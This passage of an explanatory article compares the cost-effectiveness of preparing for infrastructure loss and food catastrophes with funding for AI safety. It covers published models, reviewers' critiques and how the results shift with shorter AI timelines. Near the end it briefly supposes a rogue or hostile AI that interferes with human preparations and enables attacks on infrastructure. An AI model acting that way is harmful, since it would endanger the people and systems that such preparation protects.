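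Both papers measure benefits as a share of humanity's long-term potential, which is all the value that people and their descendants could create over thousands or even billions of years. A 10% loss could mean a one-in-ten chance of extinction, or that people survive but in a permanently worse society.

The calculation has five steps:

1. Estimate the chance of the catastrophe in any one year.
2. Multiply by the share of long-term potential that the catastrophe would destroy.
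3. Multiply by the share of that loss that preparation would avert.
4. Multiply by the number of years for which the preparation stays useful.
5. Divide by its cost.

As a formula:

benefit per dollar = annual probability × harm × share averted × years / cost

Nobody knows these numbers, so the researchers enter each one as a range. A computer picks a value from each range and does the calculation, repeating both steps 32,000 times. "88% confidence" means that preparation was more cost-effective than AI safety in about 88% of those runs.

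### Loss of electricity and industry

In 2021, Denkenberger and colleagues published two versions of the calculation for infrastructure loss. Denkenberger supplied most of the inputs for the first, with help from a conference poll. His co-author Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, supplied those for the second. These are their average figures for a worldwide loss:

| Input | Poll version | Sandberg's version |
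|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Long-term potential lost | 16% | 7% |
| Share of that loss averted | 40% | 3% |
| Years of effect | 25 | 20 |
| Cost | $30 million | $50 million |

The budget would pay for the $5 million shortwave network, writing and testing instructions, and government plans. In the poll version, each year of preparedness saves 0.003 × 0.16 × 0.40, or about 0.019%, of long-term potential. In Sandberg's version, it saves about 0.00019%, a hundredth as much. The two versions differ most in their estimates of how much good the money would do.

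The model also covers disasters that disable a tenth of the world's industry. In the poll version, these add 0.03 × 0.13 × 0.12, or about 0.047% a year, more than the worldwide disasters add. Sandberg thought such disasters would do almost no lasting harm, so they add very little in his version.

| Money spent on preparation | Poll version: average payoff relative to AI safety | Confidence that preparation is better | Sandberg's version: average payoff relative to AI safety | Confidence that preparation is better |
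|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dollars | 5,000 times | Over 99% | 20 times | 99% |
| Average over the budget | 100 times | 95% | 0.2 times | 76% |
| Last dollar | 20 times | 88% | 0.05 times | 50% |

The confidence figures can mislead because they don't reflect how much better the winning option is. In Sandberg's version, preparation wins in 76% of runs when averaged over the whole budget, but its average benefit is only a fifth of AI safety's, because AI safety usually achieves little in the model but occasionally achieves an enormous amount. On these figures, a donor who wants the highest expected benefit should choose AI safety, even though it loses in most runs. For the last dollar, preparation wins in 50% of runs, but AI safety's average benefit is 20 times higher.

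### Where the inputs came from

The poll took place at Effective Altruism Global, a 2018 conference in San Francisco. The audience heard a presentation and then estimated how much of humanity's potential a worldwide loss of industry would destroy, with and without about $30 million of preparation. People chose from broad ranges, and the highest was 10% to 100%. Half chose the highest range, and the researchers recorded each of those answers as 30%. Those answers account for nearly all of the 16% average, which would have been about 6% if everyone in that group had meant 10%.

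An even more important input, the 13% loss of potential from a regional disaster, came not from the poll but from a survey about a sudden 10% fall in world food production. The researchers point out that some regional failures could cause a food shortfall of that size. But if the affected countries were rich, their people could make up much of the shortfall by feeding less grain to animals.

The results for the first dollars also depend on both papers' assumption of diminishing returns, in which the value of another dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent. In 2021, the researchers thought people had spent less than $100,000 directly on preparing for infrastructure loss. Under this assumption, the first dollars were worth about 300 times as much as the last dollar of a $30 million budget.

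That advantage shrinks as spending rises. In Sandberg's version, once total spending reached $2 million, an additional dollar would do no more good than a dollar spent on AI safety. The cheapest steps, such as collecting instructions for making hand tools and giving them to governments and radio owners, might be worth funding in either version. The full programme is much harder to justify with Sandberg's numbers.

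### Resilient foods

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) applies the same method to sunlight loss and to smaller food shocks. It again presents two versions, one based partly on a survey and one on Sandberg's estimates.

| Input or result | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
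| Long-term potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss averted | 30% | 20% |
| Years of effect | 20 | 75 |
| Confidence that the 100 millionth dollar beats AI safety | 84% | 93% |
| Confidence that the next dollar beats AI safety | 98% | 99% |

The confidence figures come from the published journal article and differ slightly from those in an earlier draft. On average, the 100 millionth dollar does about six times as much good as a dollar for AI safety in the survey version, and about four times as much in Sandberg's version. The next dollar does 400 times as much good as a dollar for AI safety in the survey version and 100 times as much in Sandberg's.

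These results favour preparation more consistently than those for infrastructure loss, but the evidence for them is weak. The researchers sent the survey to 32 people who study global catastrophes, and eight answered. Four had links to ALLFED, and two co-wrote the paper. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that ALLFED members might overestimate both the harm of nuclear war and the value of resilient foods.

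The two versions also differ on smaller shocks. Survey respondents' average estimate was that a 10% fall in food production would destroy 13% of humanity's potential, while Sandberg's was 0.03%. Such shocks account for more than half of the benefit in the survey version, so its result is much less credible to anyone who doubts that one bad harvest could permanently damage civilisation.

The AI side of the comparison also relies on estimates, which the researchers adapted from an unpublished model by the Oxford Prioritisation Project and two Future of Humanity Institute researchers. The model's average inputs imply that AI would destroy roughly 5% of humanity's long-term potential, and that doubling all the work on AI safety would avert 3% of that loss. The model assumes a field of about 500 researchers, each costing $6 million over a career, for a total of $3 billion. Both papers compare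 preparation with the next dollar spent on AI safety after that $3 billion.

### What the reviewers said

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published three reviews of *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* in 2023. The reviewers were Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst; Anca Hanea, who studies how to combine expert judgements; and Scott Janzwood, a political scientist (David Reinstein, 2023, *Unjournal's 1st eval is up*). They gave the paper overall scores of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100.

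Bates called the topic extremely important but thought it premature to move money from AI safety to resilient foods on the basis of this paper alone. He made five main objections:

- The comparison with AI safety hides whether resilient foods are a good investment in themselves. They could look excellent simply because the AI model made safety research look poor. He wanted a comparison with doing nothing, in which private companies might develop some of the foods anyway.
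- Sandberg's version is effectively a survey of one person, who is also an author, so its agreement with the other version is weak support.
- The paper counts benefits in the distant future at full value. Economists normally give future costs and benefits less weight.
- The assumption about diminishing returns may not suit an invention. If a food is useless until its development is complete, the first dollars achieve nothing on their own.
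- He found it "prima facie absurd" that about $86 million could avert some 40% of the harm from a nuclear war between the United States and another major power. The estimate seemed to assume that food distribution would survive and that farmers and factories could easily adopt the new foods.

The authors agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. They called the weight given to future benefits an important subject for later work. They defended their treatment of the first dollars, arguing that early research and planning cost little and make later success more likely. They also said that Sandberg had not seen the inputs to the survey version when he chose his own. Most importantly for donors, they said they had wanted to attract more money to resilient foods, not take it from AI safety.

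If the programme cost ten times as much and achieved no more, its average payoff would fall from 20 times as large as that of AI safety to twice as large in the survey version, and from ten times as large to about the same in Sandberg's version.

Hanea, who gave the highest score, noted that the authors had not tested whether a differently structured model would give the same answer. Changing the inputs within their chosen ranges can't show whether it would. The authors report that reversing the result for the next dollar took three pessimistic inputs at once in the survey version and five in Sandberg's. But Bates pointed out that an input's true value could lie outside its range.

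Three of the four authors have links to ALLFED, which could gain financially if donors accepted the paper's conclusion. Janzwood thought such self-interest was common and hard to avoid, because the people who know a subject best often depend on funding for it. He considered the disclosure sufficient, and also disclosed that Sandberg was a friend who had served on his doctoral committee. The conflict of interest is a good reason to repeat the survey with people outside ALLFED, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

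A rough independent estimate for a related project, which would run pilots to test how quickly producers could scale up resilient foods, was much less favourable. It put the cost at about $260 million for each 0.01 percentage-point reduction in existential risk, the risk of extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 70% range from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. The median in the reply to Bates works out at about $2 million for the same reduction, or 1/130 as much. Despite the higher cost, the independent assessment included the judgement that someone should probably do the project.

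### If AI transforms society within ten years

Both papers count benefits over decades. The food paper acknowledges that artificial general intelligence would end these benefits early, because it would either destroy humanity or provide much better ways to survive a food crisis. Yet the average duration of the benefits is 20 to 25 years in three of the four versions and 75 years in Sandberg's version for food.

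Benefits are proportional to the number of useful years, so if an earlier arrival means preparation stops mattering after five years instead of 25, it is worth a fifth as much. The next table applies this scaling to all four versions and shows the average payoff of preparation as a multiple of AI safety's, with the value of AI safety held constant.

| Version | Spending | As published | AI in 10 years | AI in 5 years |
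|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, poll | First dollars | 5,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| | Last dollar | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| Infrastructure, Sandberg | First dollars | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| | Last dollar | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Food, survey | First dollars | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| | Last dollar | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Food, Sandberg | First dollars | 100 | 13 | 7 |
| | Last dollar | 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The first dollars spent on preparation still do better than AI safety in every version. The last dollar now does worse in both of Sandberg's versions, and only slightly better in the survey version for food if AI arrives in five years. All the figures assume that preparation works from the day donors pay for it. If the work took two of the five years, the benefit would fall by another two-fifths. Short timelines therefore favour measures useful within months, such as printed instructions and ration plans, over long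 research programmes.

Short timelines could also make AI safety more valuable than the papers assume. The food paper put spending on AI safety at about $10 million a year. At that pace, total spending would take 300 years to reach $3 billion, although donors had already pledged over $1 billion. Under the same rule of diminishing returns, another dollar would be worth three times as much as in the model if the field had spent only $1 billion when AI arrived, and half as much as in the model if it had spent $6 billion.

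The estimated danger from AI matters just as much. A donor who thinks AI will destroy 50% of humanity's potential, instead of roughly 5%, should value safety research about ten times as highly if it averts the same share of the loss. If that donor also expects AI in five years, the first dollars for food still do ten times as much good as dollars for AI safety in the survey version, but only 0.7 times as much in Sandberg's. This is a realistic test because people who expect advanced AI soon may also think it very dangerous.

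Part of the case for preparation doesn't depend on the distant future. The food paper cites an earlier estimate that preparing for a 10% fall in food production would save lives at $0.20 to $400 each. Its own estimate for AI safety is $16 to $12,000 per life, and global health charities spend roughly $900 to $7,000. If the food preparations were useful for five years instead of 20, they would cost $0.80 to $1,600 per life, which still compares well with global health. But the earlier estimate came from Denkenberger and Pearce, so it is not an independent check.

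### Do the models count disasters caused by AI?

Neither model gives preparation any explicit credit for protecting people against disasters caused by AI.

The infrastructure paper gives no probability for a deliberate blackout to stop a rogue AI, and its researchers knew of no numerical estimate for a coordinated cyberattack, with or without AI. In its survey version, the food paper bases the chance of nuclear war on an analysis of American warning systems and procedures in use since about 1975, and considers only a war between Russia and the United States that starts by mistake. It treats food disasters and AI disasters as independent. In their reply to the Unjournal, its researchers accept that AI in nuclear command systems could change the chance of war, but say modelling such links was beyond the paper's scope.

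Including these risks would raise the value of preparation. If AI-enabled attacks added 0.09 percentage points to the annual chance of a worldwide infrastructure loss in Sandberg's version, that chance would double and the benefit of preparation would nearly double. If a hostile AI kept interfering, so that the preparations worked only a third as well against those attacks, the benefit would rise by about a third.

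AI could therefore shorten the period in which preparation is useful while making those years more dangerous. In the poll version, preparing for a worldwide loss would bring as much benefit over five years with a 1.5% annual chance of that loss as over 25 years with a 0.3% chance. Nobody has shown that the risk will rise that much, but if it rises at all, the table of shorter timelines understates the benefit of preparing.

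The models also leave out the possibility that preparation might make AI developers or their regulators less careful, which could reduce its benefit. The only moral hazard the food paper includes is that countries might keep larger nuclear arsenals because they expect to survive a nuclear winter.

### The next dollar

Preventing an AI catastrophe may matter far more than preparing for one, but the next dollar could still do more good if spent on preparation. The most useful preparations may still lack money, while funders have already paid for many of the best AI safety projects. Founders Pledge gives the shortage of other donors as one of its reasons to fund resilience.

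Suppose that, at equal levels of spending, another dollar for AI safety does 100 times as much good as another dollar for preparation. If the world has spent $3 billion on AI safety and $10 million on preparation, the papers' rule of diminishing returns gives:

value of the next dollar for preparation / value of the next dollar for AI safety = (1 / 10 million) / (100 / 3 billion) = 3

The next dollar is then better spent on preparation, but only until total spending on preparation reaches $30 million, after which AI safety is again the better use. The argument therefore supports a limited programme, and it fails if the early work on preparation achieves little.

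Denkenberger and colleagues recommend using some of the first money to reduce the uncertainty, which a donor could do cheaply before paying for the rest. For example, counting unplugged radios and testing hand tools could help settle the largest disagreement between the two infrastructure estimates, which is whether preparation would avert 40% of the harm or only 3%.
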